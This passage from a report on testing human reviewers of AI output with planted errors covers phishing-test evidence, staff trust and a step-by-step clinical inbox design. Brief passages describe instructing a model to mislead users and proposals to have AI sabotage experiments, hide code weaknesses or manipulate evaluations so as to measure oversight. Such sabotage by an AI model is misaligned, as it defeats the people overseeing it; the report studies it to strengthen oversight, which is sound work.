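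Liu and colleagues also analysed tests where labellers get a bonus for passing. Labellers adjust their effort to the bonus and the test, so adding questions helps more slowly than you would expect from ordinary statistics. The company's loss from not seeing their effort shrinks roughly in proportion to 1 ÷ √(n log n), where n is the number of questions. Going from 25 questions to 100 reduces this loss by a little more than half.

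Secrecy matters less if the purpose is to teach. *The challenge of variable effort crowdsourcing and how visible gold can help* reports tests of standard ways to improve the work of people drawing boxes around objects in images. The only one that helped was to include known-answer questions, openly marked as such, and regularly tell workers how accurate they were. The insurer could do the same with practice summaries, but should keep those results apart from those of the secret tests, because people may try harder when they know they are being tested.

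### What to report

The manager's report should give the counts as well as the percentages, with a separate line for each type of error. The table shows invented figures for the whole department over one month.

| Item | Shown | Flagged | Rate | 95% interval | Median reading time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong accident date | 60 | 51 | 85% | 74–92% | 2.1 minutes |
| Injury left out | 40 | 20 | 50% | 35–65% | 2.3 minutes |
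| Checked sound summary | 200 | 12 | 6% | 3–10% | 2.0 minutes |

Reviewers catch 71% of the planted errors overall but only half of the missing injuries, so the overall rate alone would hide the department's main weakness.

The last line gives the false alarm rate. Reading time belongs in the table because it can explain a change in the catch rate. If the catch rate for missing injuries rises to 70% but the median reading time doubles, the reviewers may have improved only because they slowed down, and the company will have to reduce the quota to keep the gain.

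The manager should decide before the month begins which comparison matters most, because with enough error types, teams and weekdays to compare, at least one will appear to have improved. Any estimate of how many real errors remain should include the assumption behind it, for example "8 if real errors are as easy to catch as planted ones, and 16 if they are half as easy".

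## Telling staff and responding to failures

The insurance reviewers will eventually learn that the manager plants errors in their queue. Critics of phishing simulations say that this kind of discovery makes staff anxious, less confident and less willing to ask the security team for help. A similar reaction would seriously harm the insurer, because the manager relies on reviewers to report real errors and to admit when they have missed one. Few researchers have measured these effects, and the most vivid evidence of distrust comes from tests that went wrong publicly.

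### What researchers have measured

*Simulated Stress* (Schöps, Gutfleisch and colleagues, 2024) surveyed employees of a manufacturing company immediately after a phishing test. In January 2023 the company sent each of its more than 16,000 employees one of three fake emails, unannounced. Of these employees, 4,520 clicked on the link and 3,034 reported the email. Both groups then saw an invitation to a short questionnaire, and 309 people who had clicked and 99 who had reported completed it.

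| Average answer | Clicked | Reported |
|---|---|---|
| Stress right now (1 to 10) | 5.40 | 3.39 |
| Stress on an average working day (1 to 10) | 5.50 | 4.81 |
| Confidence in dealing with phishing (1 to 5) | 3.56 | 4.10 |

Schöps and colleagues conclude that the phishing test raised stress among people who clicked. But these people were about as stressed as they said they were on an ordinary day, while those who reported the email were much calmer than usual. When asked how their stress had changed, people who clicked put it on average only a quarter of a step higher on a five-step scale, and those who reported the email put it about a quarter of a step lower. Much of the difference between the two groups therefore seems to come from people feeling good about passing. A few people reacted more severely than these averages suggest, including one who clicked and wrote of now feeling "worthless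 within the company".

The difference in confidence is harder to interpret because nobody measured confidence before the test. People who are bad at spotting phishing may already have known they were. Of the 196 people who had clicked and answered the open questions, 18 described losing confidence because of the test. In separate interviews with 21 employees, four said the campaign had lowered their confidence and eight said it had raised it. Losing some confidence may be useful for a person who believed they could never be fooled.

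Most of these employees liked the programme. Of the 268 who gave usable answers to the open questions, 84% called it effective and two complained that it created mistrust. All 21 interviewees approved of it, and 11 wanted the emails more often. The ETH interviews were also mostly favourable. However, only 5.4% of the people Schöps and colleagues could have surveyed completed the questionnaire, and anyone angry about being tricked may have closed the page. Others may have suspected the questionnaire was part of the test.

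The critics' most important claim is that tests make people less willing to report problems, but a bank studied by Doing and colleagues provides some evidence against it. In November 2022 the bank sent fake emails to about half of its 60,000 employees. The number of different people reporting emails rose during the campaign, and some of them reported nothing else all year. Reports of malicious emails did not rise, but employees still don't appear to have been afraid to report. However, reporting a suspicious email is much easier than admitting to having typed a password into a fake website, and the bank's figures do not cover such admissions.

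### Tests that caused a public backlash

On Sunday 18 August 2024, employees of the University of California, Santa Cruz, received an email headed "Emergency Notification: Ebola Virus Case on Campus". It said a colleague had caught the virus on a visit to South Africa. The university's information security division had invented the case for a phishing test. The student health centre had to publish a correction, *Phishing email with misleading health information* (UCSC, 2024), the same day.

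According to Lookout, a local news site, the university's head of information security apologised on Monday for causing "unnecessary panic, potentially undermining trust in public health messaging". Alicia Riley, a professor who studies deaths from infectious disease, had at first believed the email. When she reported it, she got a reply giving her the "good news" that she had spotted a simulated phishing email. She objected that the subject was in poor taste and that blaming South Africa added to racist misinformation about outbreaks. The university said it was working to prevent a repeat.

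Oregon Health & Science University also raised false hopes in April 2022, when it sent employees a phishing test offering up to $7,500 to help with hardship caused by the pandemic. AP (2022) reported that the university had copied the wording from a real phishing email so that nobody else would fall for it. Employees complained anyway, and the university apologised, saying that the real scam had been exploitative and that its own version had felt the same. The university could have shown everyone the real email, clearly labelled as a scam, which would have warned them sooner without promising them money.

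Newfoundland and Labrador Health Services made a similar mistake in June 2026, when it sent staff a phishing test offering an extra paid day off. SC Media's *Canadian healthcare organization apologizes for insensitive phishing test* (2026) explains that the test was badly received because staff were busy introducing a new software system and nurses were already struggling to get time off amid burnout and staff shortages. Canadian HR Reporter's *'Nothing short of cruel'* (2026) quotes the union's description of the test in its title. The interim chief executive said the exercise had "missed a mark" and promised to review future ones.

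Employers seem slow to learn from each other. In December 2020, the internet company GoDaddy apologised for a phishing test that offered a fake $650 Christmas bonus, which about 500 employees clicked on, according to NDTV. Nearly six years later, the New York Knicks basketball team used free championship rings as bait. Udinmwen (2026) reports in *New York Knicks tricked employees with fake email in cyber test* that the team called this "an unfortunate mistake".

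Where we know what people objected to, it was mainly the bait. The president of the Canadian nurses' union accepted that staff need cybersecurity education but wanted employers to provide it respectfully. These stories show that an employer can lose goodwill with a single email, but they can't show how often tests damage trust, because a fake parcel notice that upsets nobody doesn't make the news.

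A wrong accident date carries less of this risk, because it involves no promise to the reviewer and concerns a stranger's claim. But reviewers of other AI output may see medical results, threats or reports of abuse. A manager who invents a dying child to test them could cause much the same anger as the fake Ebola case. Managers also should not plant errors about the reviewer's own pay, health or job.

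### The case against covert tests

Some security experts think better bait would not solve the problem. *On Fire Drills and Phishing Tests* (2024), a post by Google's security team, compares phishing tests with early fire evacuation tests, which sometimes took people by surprise and were more likely to injure them than to improve their chances of survival. Survival rates rose when builders added wider doors, lighted exit signs and, later, sprinklers. Announced drills replaced the surprise tests.

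Google has to run phishing tests every year under FedRAMP, the American government's security programme for cloud services. In its post, Google complains that the programme's guidance requires companies to bypass their normal defences, so the tests exaggerate the danger. It also says that employees feel the security team is tricking them, and that they overload the team with thousands of needless reports. Google gives no measurements of trust, so this is testimony from people who run the tests rather than a study of their effects.

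Google proposes a "phishing fire drill" as an alternative. The email opens with a notice that it is a phishing email sent as a drill. It describes what a real attacker might ask for and includes instructions for reporting the email. The company records how many people complete the exercise, how long the first report takes, and how many reports arrive within 1, 4, 8 and 24 hours.

Unlike a fire, a wrong date in an AI summary doesn't set off an alarm, so an announced drill can't measure whether reviewers would notice it. A drill can teach them what to do once they find an error. The insurance manager could hand out a summary labelled as wrong and have each reviewer flag it, stop the payment and warn colleagues. A drill might also work as a reminder, which is probably the most useful part of a phishing test. Lain and colleagues suggest drills for this reason, but neither they nor Google compared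 drills with covert tests.

Volkamer, Sasse and Boehm argue in *Analysing Simulated Phishing Campaigns for Staff* that an organisation running these campaigns "attacks" its own staff while they are trying to do their jobs, and that people who fail may decide they can't recognise phishing at all. Some then report everything they are unsure about, while others click on every link in protest. Volkamer and colleagues also say they have seen several organisations abandon or scale back campaigns because their helpdesks could not cope. They would rather organisations spent the money on technical protection, a good reporting system and other ways of raising awareness.

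Their best argument is that people who fall for a real attack may assume it was another test and that the company has already recorded their failure, so they tell nobody. A reviewer who realises that a summary they approved an hour ago was wrong could do the same. Telling reviewers about each planted error immediately prevents this confusion. If the manager wants to save the feedback for later, reviewers need a firm rule to report every mistake they notice, even if they think it was a test.

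Planted tests may also discourage staff from warning each other. When Schöps and colleagues interviewed 21 employees, eight thought that staff should not discuss a phishing campaign while it was going on, because a warning would spoil the test. In a real attack, the company would want them to warn each other immediately. The insurance manager should therefore tell reviewers to warn their colleagues about any error they find, and accept that this will sometimes spoil a test.

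Much of the remaining case relies on reasoning and professional experience. For instance, Volkamer and colleagues do not say how many people click in protest. Supporters can reply that most employees researchers have asked approve of the tests, and that some value the chance to make mistakes safely. This reply is only moderately strong, because both the surveys and the interviews relied on volunteers. Planted tests can clearly damage trust, but nobody has shown that they usually do.

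### Announcing the programme without the dates

Mystery shopping has the same problem, since employees may come to see the shoppers as spies. Erstad (1998), in *Mystery shopping programmes and human resource management*, argues that employers can avoid this by involving employees at every stage, and that employees should know which points the shopper will assess and what standard the company expects. This is management advice, not an experimental result, but it fits Wilson's later finding that staff have to accept the deception before they take the results seriously.

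CREST's *Phishing your staff*, a policy brief, likewise advises against secret programmes, because people who discover one feel they are under surveillance. Volkamer and colleagues point out that announcing a programme also has drawbacks. Staff scrutinise more messages than usual and phone colleagues to check that they sent them, which takes time and makes the results look better than they would in an ordinary week.

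The manager can avoid most of this by announcing a permanent programme but not the timing of any test. Reviewers then won't know when to be more careful. The programme probably wouldn't stay secret for long anyway. Four of the 21 people Schöps and colleagues interviewed had heard about the unannounced campaign from coworkers. Phishing tests had been routine for years at the company in the second ETH trial, and Lain and colleagues think this may be why employees accepted them.

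None of these studies randomly assigned staff to an announced or a secret programme and then compared their trust in management, so the case for announcing rests on judgement, though the judgement is fairly easy. If the purpose is deterrence, staff have to be told anyway. If the purpose is measurement, a general announcement may raise the catch rate a little, but rumours will do the same after the first few tests.

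Involving reviewers in writing the planted errors could also make their work more interesting. Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025), in *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, ran four workshops in which people from psychology and computer science checked an AI system's grading of student tests. They had 20 minutes for two exercises with 41 answers each. Participants often tried to check every answer, which they found frustrating and ineffective. They wanted clear responsibilities, a meaningful contribution and contact with others doing the same job. The study didn't involve planted errors, but helping to write them could give experienced reviewers such a contribution. Reviewers could take turns, and would have to sit out the tests that used their items.

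### Consultation, consent and surveillance

In some countries the employer can't decide all this alone. Volkamer and colleagues explain that a German organisation must consult its works council, a body that represents employees, about any measure that covertly assesses staff. Data protection law may also prevent an employer from identifying individuals, particularly in Europe. These rules still allow research and measurement. Schöps and colleagues worked with the company's works council and got approval from it and from the data protection teams in the countries where the company operates. Their questionnaire collected no personal information.

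Asking reviewers to consent to each planted error would spoil the test, but they can agree beforehand to a programme with stated limits. That agreement means less if they could lose their jobs for refusing. Talking to a union or works council therefore protects reviewers better than adding a clause to their contracts, because representatives can bargain over the limits and ask for changes later.

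The limits should cover the records as well as the tests. To interpret a miss, the insurance manager may need to know which documents the reviewer opened and for how long. The manager could also use the same log to see who works slowly after lunch or takes long breaks. Using the log that way would turn a test of the review process into general surveillance, even if the original announcement promised otherwise. Reviewers should know what the log contains, who can read it and when the company will delete it.

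### Individual or group results

For most purposes the manager needs only group results, separated by type of error. Erstad likewise recommends using mystery shoppers' reports to find faults in the service, not to appraise individual employees. A reviewer's own score is also unreliable unless that reviewer has seen hundreds of planted errors.

Staff may want to see group results. Schöps and colleagues interviewed 21 employees, and nine wanted more information about how the phishing campaign had gone. The manager should publish results only for teams large enough to hide each person's score, because in a team of three people will guess who missed the error.

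A manager should privately tell a reviewer who has missed an error, since telling people they have failed seems to help more than saying nothing. The manager can do this without publishing a score, sending the result to the reviewer's supervisor or keeping it in a personnel file.

### Coaching, retraining or discipline

Many organisations do much more than give feedback. CREST surveyed security awareness professionals about how their organisations respond to staff who cause security problems, including phishing.

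| Response | Share of organisations |
|---|---|
| Tell the line manager | 63% |
| Make the person retake online training | 51% |
| Arrange a one-to-one meeting with security staff | 49% |
| Take disciplinary action | 42% |
| Reduce access to sensitive systems | 32% |
| Lock the computer until the person finishes training | 17% |
| Name and shame | 15% |

CREST also ran a laboratory experiment in which participants who fell for a phishing email got a brief training message, had to take a compulsory course or lost a performance payment. All three responses made people less likely to fall for later phishing emails. But the course and the lost payment also made people more anxious, increased their mental workload and seemed unfair to them, and the course harmed their performance on their main task. The brief message had none of these drawbacks.

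This is the best evidence for responding gently, although a laboratory experiment can't show how people feel about a manager they will see again tomorrow. The ETH trial with the warnings also partly tested compulsory training, because employees in the warning groups had to take a course after failing twice. Those who had to take it did no better afterwards than similar employees who had voluntary training or none. The researchers could easily have missed a real benefit, because only about 20 people in the group they analysed had failed twice.

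Some evidence from mystery shopping supports coaching, though not from a randomised trial. There is evidence that a mild threat of discipline reduces failures over a few weeks, but hardly any about what formal warnings or dismissals do over a year, or whether they stop people from admitting mistakes. Volkamer and colleagues call it legally and ethically indefensible to punish people for failing to do something impossible, and the NCSC makes a similar point about entrapment.

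Tying scores to pay creates another problem, because it rewards reviewers for flagging almost everything. Suppose the reviewer loses M pounds for missing a planted error, and a needless flag costs them F pounds' worth of time and trouble. If p is the chance that a summary contains a planted error, flagging it is worthwhile for the reviewer when:

p > F ÷ (F + M)

If a miss costs £60 and a needless flag costs £1, the reviewer should flag any summary with more than a 1.6% chance of containing a planted error. With 20 planted errors among 1,020 summaries, the average chance is 2% before the reviewer reads anything. A reviewer who flagged the whole queue unread would lose £1,000, and one who approved it all unread would lose £1,200. A conscientious reviewer would do better than either, but would still have a reason to flag summaries they believe are almost certainly correct.

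The manager could fine reviewers for false alarms too. If each needless flag cost a reviewer £12, they would flag a summary only if the chance of an error was above one in six. They would then not report a one in ten chance that a letter gives the wrong dose of a drug, though the company would want to know.

No study here measured what happens to false alarms when an employer ties a reviewer's pay to planted errors, so this argument relies on reasoning about incentives. But staff can become suspicious even without money at stake. A few weeks after the bank's phishing campaign, reports of harmless emails peaked because many employees had reported the same genuine message, which told them to change their expired passwords within 60 minutes. Their suspicion was reasonable, and rewriting the message would have been a better response than penalizing anyone for a false alarm.

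Pay and discipline should therefore depend on conduct that the reviewer controls, such as opening the claim form and recording checks honestly, and not on the catch rate. A reviewer who keeps missing errors despite doing the checks may need coaching, more time or different work. If the manager promises not to punish anyone for missing a planted error, that must also cover honest misses of real errors. Reviewers can't tell the two apart when they approve a summary, and the company most needs them to admit to missing the real ones.

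## Running planted tests on AI reviewers, step by step

Two groups of researchers have proposed planted tests specifically for people who check AI output. Both proposals are detailed enough to try, but neither includes evidence from such reviewers.

### Reliance drills and canaries

Hunter and colleagues call someone over-reliant if they try to follow AI advice on a problem they would solve better alone. In their five-step reliance drill, the organisation decides what mistake to add to the AI's output, assesses the risk, runs the drill, checks whether it caused any harm, and deals with any over-reliance found.

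Someone can add the mistake by hand or instruct the AI to make it. Hunter and colleagues told GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model, to mislead the user with a false answer and a convincing explanation. When they asked which heart disorder goes with a particular heart sound, it answered aortic stenosis instead of the correct answer it normally gives, atrial septal defect. This method takes little effort, but a person still has to check the results. In an earlier draft of their paper, they used it to produce an explanation of why the average human has three hearts.

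The paper's main example is a group of doctors who use AI to draft emails to patients. The organisation plants a small but important medical error in about one draft in 1,000. The email system blocks sending during the drill, and doctors can suspend drills when a message is urgent. If a doctor tries to send the flawed email, the organisation points out the mistake immediately. Doctors who keep missing errors might have to take a "Reliance Safety Course". If many doctors miss them, the organisation might redesign the work or, in the extreme case, stop using the AI.

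Hunter and colleagues compare this with phishing simulations, and expect large organisations to run their own drills while smaller ones hire specialists. The comparison shows that somebody could sell reliance drills, but it gives less reason to think the drills would work, since a warning followed by a course is close to the embedded training that had so little effect in the phishing trials.

A missed error also doesn't prove over-reliance as they define it. A tired doctor who overlooks a wrong dose in a draft might have written the wrong dose unaided. To tell the difference, the organisation would have to measure how well the doctor does without AI.

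Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, call their planted errors "canaries". They argue that overseeing AI wears down the skills and attention that oversight needs, so they treat a missed canary as a sign that the reviewer's judgement has declined. A miss could trigger a break, a move to other work or retraining. They cite evidence from airport X-ray screening to support testing people this way. They also warn that such monitoring is workplace surveillance, and that a measure can lose its value once people work towards it.

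One missed planted error is weak evidence that a reviewer is tired, so it is a poor trigger for a break. Suppose a reviewer is tired a quarter of the time, and misses 60% of planted errors when tired and 40% when fresh. After one miss, the chance that the reviewer is tired rises only from 25% to 33%. After three misses in a row it is 53%, but a reviewer who sees three planted errors a week will have slept several times between the first miss and the third. It makes more sense to schedule breaks at set times and use planted errors to check whether the schedule works.

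*The safety failures we are not instrumenting* (2026) also recommends "periodic blind challenge sets" for systems that are right often enough to earn people's trust. But no organisation appears to have published results from planted tests on its own AI reviewers, though some companies may be running such tests privately. Nobody appears to have run the trial that Hunter and colleagues outlined in 2024 either. More broadly, Dhanorkar and colleagues complain that most work on human oversight of AI is either theory or controlled studies with artificial tasks.

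Anthropic's test with a dangerous command comes close, but it used paid testers in a study, not staff doing their jobs. *How Children Design and Reason about Trustworthy AI Chatbots* (2026) describes a similar test in a classroom. Students wrote instructions for their own chatbots, and an automatic grader rated them. If any part of the rating was low, the software secretly rewrote the chatbot's reply to be fluent but wrong, and students could not switch this off. But the students were learning how chatbots fail, and those who wrote good instructions saw fewer errors, so the arrangement is of little help in deciding how to test professional reviewers.

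### A team of ten who review patient messages

Suppose ten clinicians share an inbox for a group of medical practices. An AI system drafts replies to patients' messages, and a clinician edits, sends or rejects each draft. Each clinician handles 60 drafts a day, so the team handles 3,000 in a five-day week.

An experiment published by Biro and colleagues in 2025 suggests that such a team could miss many errors. Twenty primary care doctors each received 18 patient messages with AI-drafted replies, 4 of which contained errors, according to PCMed Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*. Each error got past 13 to 15 of the doctors, and between 35% and 45% of the flawed drafts went out unedited, according to epocrates, a medical reference service. All but one of the doctors sent at least one flawed reply, Medical Economics' *pros and cons of ai patient portal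 messages* reports. No real patients were waiting for these replies, so the doctors may have taken less care than usual. However, more than a fifth of the drafts contained errors, and people usually miss a larger share when errors are rarer.

**State the purpose.** The team's medical director wants to know what share of harmful errors reach patients and which kinds get through most often. Since the purpose is measurement, the director does not need a score for each clinician. The director decides beforehand what result would require action, such as a catch rate below 80%. Staff are told about the programme, its limits and who will see the results, but not when the tests will come.

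**Assess the risk.** The director lists everything a clinician might do after reading a false draft. They might send it, phone the patient, change a prescription or copy the text into the medical record, and a block on sending prevents only the first. The safest solution is to use fictional patients, as Evans and colleagues did with their mammograms, because nobody is then waiting for the reply and a phone call reaches only the director's office. Clinicians should also be able to suspend the tests when the inbox contains an emergency, since even a harmless test takes up time.

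**Prepare the items.** The director prepares 40 errors of the kinds the AI makes, using published error rates as a starting point. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026) cites a study of AI-written clinical summaries that found hallucinations, or invented content, in 1.47% of cases and omissions in 3.45%. A test made up only of invented facts would leave out the more common problem. Dartmouth's *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients* (2026) adds that AI drafts contain unnecessary details, which doctors spend time removing.

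Deleting text from a draft can make a better test than inserting an error. *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?* (2026) describes a benchmark of 100 errors planted in research papers, ten in each. The first set was so basic that AI models caught nearly all of them, and making good errors turned out to require removing text as well as adding mistakes. The director could plant an omission in the draft reply to a fictional patient who takes warfarin, a blood thinner, and has started taking ibuprofen for a sore back. The original draft tells the patient to stop the ibuprofen and speak to a clinician, because the combination can cause serious bleeding. The planted version omits this warning and keeps the advice about stretching.

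Real messages make good models for fictional ones, but they need careful rewriting. In *A Secure User Interface for Preclinical Evaluation of AI*, Gleason, Kidu and colleagues (2026) tested software that removes names, dates and other identifying details from patient messages. The software found 95.1% of these details, and because it missed some, they still treated every processed message as confidential. The director should therefore have a person change the story as well as the name. Each rewritten message also needs the same trial run and answer-key check as any other planted item.

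**Choosing the rate.** The director chooses a rate of one in 100 for the first month. At the one in 1,000 suggested by Hunter and colleagues, the team would see only 12 planted errors in four weeks. If it caught half of them, the 95% interval for its catch rate would run from 25% to 75%. At one in 100, it would see 120, and the interval would narrow to between 41% and 59%. Each clinician would spend a few minutes a week reviewing three extra drafts.

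**The software inserts planted drafts at random.** Each of the 40 errors goes to three clinicians, on the same day if possible, before they can discuss it. By comparing their results, the director can tell whether a clinician missed an error because it was difficult or because they were having a bad day.

**Block release.** The planted drafts sit in a separate store that is not connected to the system that sends messages. This is safer than marking them "do not send" in the ordinary system, because a software fault could remove the mark. If the test software crashes, the planted draft should disappear. The director should rehearse the whole process before it starts, but a rehearsal cannot replace a safe design. Even if 300 trial attempts to send a draft all failed, the true rate of escapes could still be as high as about 1%.

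**Reveal the test.** As soon as the clinician sends or rejects a planted draft, the screen shows a notice that it was a test and that the patient does not exist. If the clinician missed the error, the screen also shows the missing warning and the line of the record that mentions warfarin. The same notice appears if the clinician tries to prescribe something for the fictional patient.

**Debrief.** At the end of the month the team discusses the errors without saying who missed which. Hunter and colleagues suggest reminding people at this point that the AI makes mistakes but can also notice things a doctor would overlook. The director should ask what people looked at before approving a draft, whether they had time to open the record, and whether the tests have changed how they review ordinary drafts.

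**Scoring the results.** Because clinicians edit drafts as well as flag them, a test counts as a catch if the final reply no longer contains the error, whether the clinician corrected it or rejected the draft. If the clinician only makes the greeting friendlier and the warning is still missing, the test counts as a miss. To measure false alarms, the director picks ordinary drafts at random after the team has dealt with them. Two other clinicians judge the AI's original text without seeing what the reviewer did, and the director counts how often reviewers rejected a sound draft or changed correct medical advice. At five minutes per judgement, 120 drafts take the two judges about 20 hours in total. If the judges find an error that was sent to a patient, the practice must contact that patient.

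The table shows invented results for the first month.

| Item | Shown | Caught or wrongly changed | Rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong dose or instruction | 42 | 33 | 79% | 64–88% |
| Missing warning or follow-up | 60 | 24 | 40% | 29–53% |
| Detail the record does not support | 18 | 12 | 67% | 44–84% |
| Checked sound draft | 120 | 12 | 10% | 6–17% |

The true uncertainty about each kind of error is somewhat larger, because the 60 missing warnings come from only 20 different drafts.

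**Decide what to change.** The team caught 69 of the 120 errors, well below the director's 80%, and was weakest on omissions. The director could show the patient's medicines and a list of the patient's questions beside each draft, which would probably help more than telling the ten reviewers to be more careful. After a month with the new screen, the director plants 40 new errors of the same kinds and difficulty. If the catch rate for omissions rises to 70% and false alarms stay near 10%, the screen is probably helping.

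A team that reviews code changes can follow the same steps with a few differences. The team puts the planted change in a separate copy of the program that nobody can merge into the real one. Reviewers need the original request, the full list of changes and a way to run the code. Dissanayake and colleagues found that many people ran general checks that could not reveal the defect, so the log should record what each reviewer tested as well as whether they approved the change. The director can then see whether the team needs more time or better tests.

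### Hazards of planting errors in live AI work

A planted error can end up in real work. In the inbox, using fictional patients removes most of this risk, but an AI agent is harder to contain because it acts on its own earlier work. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) uses the term "contamination" for a faulty state that an agent keeps and reuses. If somebody plants a false figure in an agent's notes, the agent may copy it into a report, a spreadsheet and an email before the reviewer has looked at anything. The tester should therefore change only what the reviewer sees and leave the agent's files alone, as Anthropic did when it displayed a dangerous command in place of a harmless one. Somebody should also keep a list of all planted items and check at the end of each day that every one has been removed.

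Reviewers' responses to planted errors can end up in training data, because AI companies often train models on people's reactions. Mitchell and colleagues describe how this could go wrong even without planted tests. Tired reviewers approve fluent drafts without reading them closely, developers count the approvals as successes, and training then favours drafts that are easy to approve. Planted tests would add approvals of deliberately wrong text, and rejections that penalise the model for mistakes it didn't make. The organisation should give every planted item a hidden identifier, remove all such items before anyone uses the data for training or accuracy statistics, and search the exported file to make sure none remain. If an outside company supplies the AI, planting the error by editing the model's finished draft also keeps false instructions out of the supplier's records.

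If reviewers in the tests approve 60% of drafts that are missing a warning, their approval is poor evidence that a draft is complete, and nobody should train a model as if it were good evidence.

Some reviewers may try to avoid the tests. Hunter and colleagues worry that people will switch to AI systems from the internet, where nobody plants errors. A clinician who pastes a patient's message into a public chatbot creates a privacy problem as well as a gap in oversight. The best safeguard is to keep the tests short and the consequences of a miss mild, so that people have little reason to switch. The director can also watch for a sudden rise in replies that clinicians seem to have written from scratch. That could mean they are using another tool, or that they no longer trust the drafts, so the director should ask why before accusing anyone.

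Reviewers may also start rejecting sound output, and in some experiments they already reject plenty of it. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), the AI's advice was correct in 75% of trials. Participants overrode it in 30.5% of trials, and about two thirds of those overrides were of correct advice. With one interface, participants overrode 44% of wrong advice and followed 68% of correct advice, so they responded appropriately in 62% of trials. With another, they overrode only 35% of wrong advice but followed 77% of correct advice, which raised the total to 67%. A manager who counted only caught errors would have chosen the first interface, even though participants responded appropriately less often with it.

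The safeguard is to measure false alarms from the start and set a limit on them, as the director did for catches. Feedback should also cover sound drafts, because clinicians who hear only about the errors they missed may reasonably conclude that changing more drafts is always safer.

Errors planted today may also differ from those the next model makes. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) argues that AI-written research is likely to contain errors unlike those humans make, and that training on human feedback favours work that looks correct to human judges. The errors that remain will tend to be the ones people don't spot. Planted errors taken from last year's model could therefore overstate how well reviewers handle this year's.

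Reviewers may also change when the model does. Harvard's D3 research institute describes an experiment by Dell'Acqua in which people with a weaker AI learned its faults and made up for them, while people with a better AI worked faster and delegated more. After each upgrade, the director should have experienced clinicians slowly check a fresh sample of approved drafts, and then the director should replace planted errors that the new model no longer makes. A few old errors are worth keeping for a month or two. If reviewers suddenly miss more of those, the model's better reputation may have made them less careful.

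### When to use a separate training environment

Hunter and colleagues say that some work is too dangerous for live drills, with nuclear command and control the clearest case. They also advise caution where people work under time pressure, where decisions are open-ended or irreversible, or where there are few fail-safes. A live test is acceptable only if the organisation can stop every consequence of a miss, a short delay would hurt nobody, and the reviewer has no other way to act on the false information. Otherwise, the organisation should run the test in a separate environment.

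The patient inbox can meet all three conditions, but an AI system that advises emergency dispatchers cannot, because a dispatcher who spends 30 seconds on a fictional heart attack may be late for a real one. If an engineer supervises an agent with access to a hospital's live medication records, the drill should also use a copy of the records, because the engineer might try to repair the planted fault and damage something real.

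Gleason and colleagues built a separate environment of this kind at Johns Hopkins University to evaluate AI for patient messages. It ran behind the institution's firewall on 6,941 messages from 497 patient accounts and never touched the live record system. They built it to test the AI, but a hospital could use the same arrangement to drill the people who review the AI's work. Clinicians and other advisers who tried it asked for more information about each patient. Reviewers in a drill would need that information too, because they can't catch a dangerous drug combination without seeing what the patient takes.

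People in a training environment know they are being tested, so they will probably catch more than they would at work. Hunter and colleagues suggest long military drills to imitate the strain of real monitoring. That should help, but the results will still be a better measure of what people can do than of what they usually do.

A separate environment is also the right place to test whether people would notice deliberate sabotage by an AI. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) proposes telling an AI system to sabotage experiments, insert hidden weaknesses into code or manipulate evaluation results, and then recording what share of these actions an organisation's oversight detects. It rates the feasibility as low to moderate, because the organisation needs both a realistic copy of its research systems and models that will attempt the sabotage. Planting a few wrong doses in an inbox would not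 test whether people notice sabotage, because ordinary mistakes aren't deliberately hidden.

### A trial that could settle the main question

Hunter and colleagues propose a randomised trial with about 150 medical students. Each would have an hour to answer 50 to 100 difficult multiple-choice questions, or roughly 36 to 72 seconds per question. One group would work without AI, a second would receive AI advice generated beforehand, and a third would receive the same advice plus a drill. In the drill, the AI's advice would be wrong on one or two unscored questions, and the students would get feedback before continuing.

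The researchers would then count the questions on which the students without AI did better than each group with AI. If the count were lower for the drill group, the drill would seem to have reduced over-reliance. They would also compare total scores, in case the drill had made students reject good advice.

This would be a cheap and useful first experiment, but a negative result would mean little. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of *d* standard deviations between two groups, researchers need roughly this many people in each:

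n = 2 × (2.8 ÷ d)²

With 50 students per group, *d* is 0.56. If students' scores have a standard deviation of ten percentage points, the smallest difference the trial could reliably detect is about five and a half points. One or two drills might well have a smaller effect. The count of questions on which one group does better is also noisy, because with groups of 50, one will do slightly better on many questions by chance. It would be better to compare how often students in each group follow the AI on questions it gets wrong.

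The proposed trial also can't show why a drill works, because students in the drill group see extra errors, learn that the AI can be wrong and get feedback on their answers. Hunter and colleagues suggest in a footnote that researchers could add a group that sees the planted errors without feedback. A group that gets only a reminder would be just as valuable, because reminders did well in the phishing trials. The table shows a larger version of the trial for people who review patient messages.

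| Group | What happens for one month | What the group is for |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | Clinicians write the replies themselves | Shows which errors people avoid unaided |
| AI only | Clinicians review ordinary drafts | Baseline for the other AI groups |
| Reminder | A notice each morning says that some drafts contain errors | Tests whether a plain warning is enough |
| Planted errors without feedback | One draft in 100 contains a planted error | Tests the effect of meeting more errors |
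| Planted errors with feedback | The same, and the screen explains each test | Tests whether the lesson adds anything |

The planting then stops. In the following week, all four AI groups review the same 100 test drafts, mixed into their ordinary work. Five drafts contain errors of a kind the researchers planted earlier, and five contain errors of a kind they never planted. Four weeks later, everyone reviews another 100. The second review would show whether any benefit lasts, and the results on unfamiliar errors would show whether people have become better reviewers or only learned to look for missing warnings. The other 90 drafts in each set are sound, so the researchers can count false alarms.

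Reviewers talk to their colleagues, so the researchers should assign whole teams to a group. This requires more people, because members of a team tend to resemble each other. The number needed rises by a factor of:

1 + (m − 1) × ρ

Here *m* is the size of a team and ρ is the share of the variation in scores that comes from differences between teams. To detect a difference of 0.3 standard deviations, the trial needs about 174 people per group if they work separately. If they work in teams of ten and ρ is 0.05, it needs about 250 per group, or 1,000 across the four AI groups. That is too many for a single medical practice, but a large hospital system or an AI company with thousands of contractors could run the trial.

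The researchers should name their main outcome in advance, ideally the catch rate for unfamiliar errors four weeks later, reported with the false alarm rate. If the feedback group catches more than the reminder group without raising more false alarms, reviewers learn something from planted tests that they don't learn from a reminder. If the two groups do equally well, organisations don't need to plant errors to teach reviewers. If catches and false alarms rise together, the tests have mostly made people suspicious. If the group without feedback does better during the month of planting but not afterwards, planting helps only while it continues.

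### If reviewers still miss too much

Suppose the medical director has improved the screen and retested the team a month later, but the reviewers still catch only half of the harmful errors. If 1% of the AI's 3,000 weekly drafts contain such an error, about 15 flawed replies reach patients every week, and more tests will not fix this.

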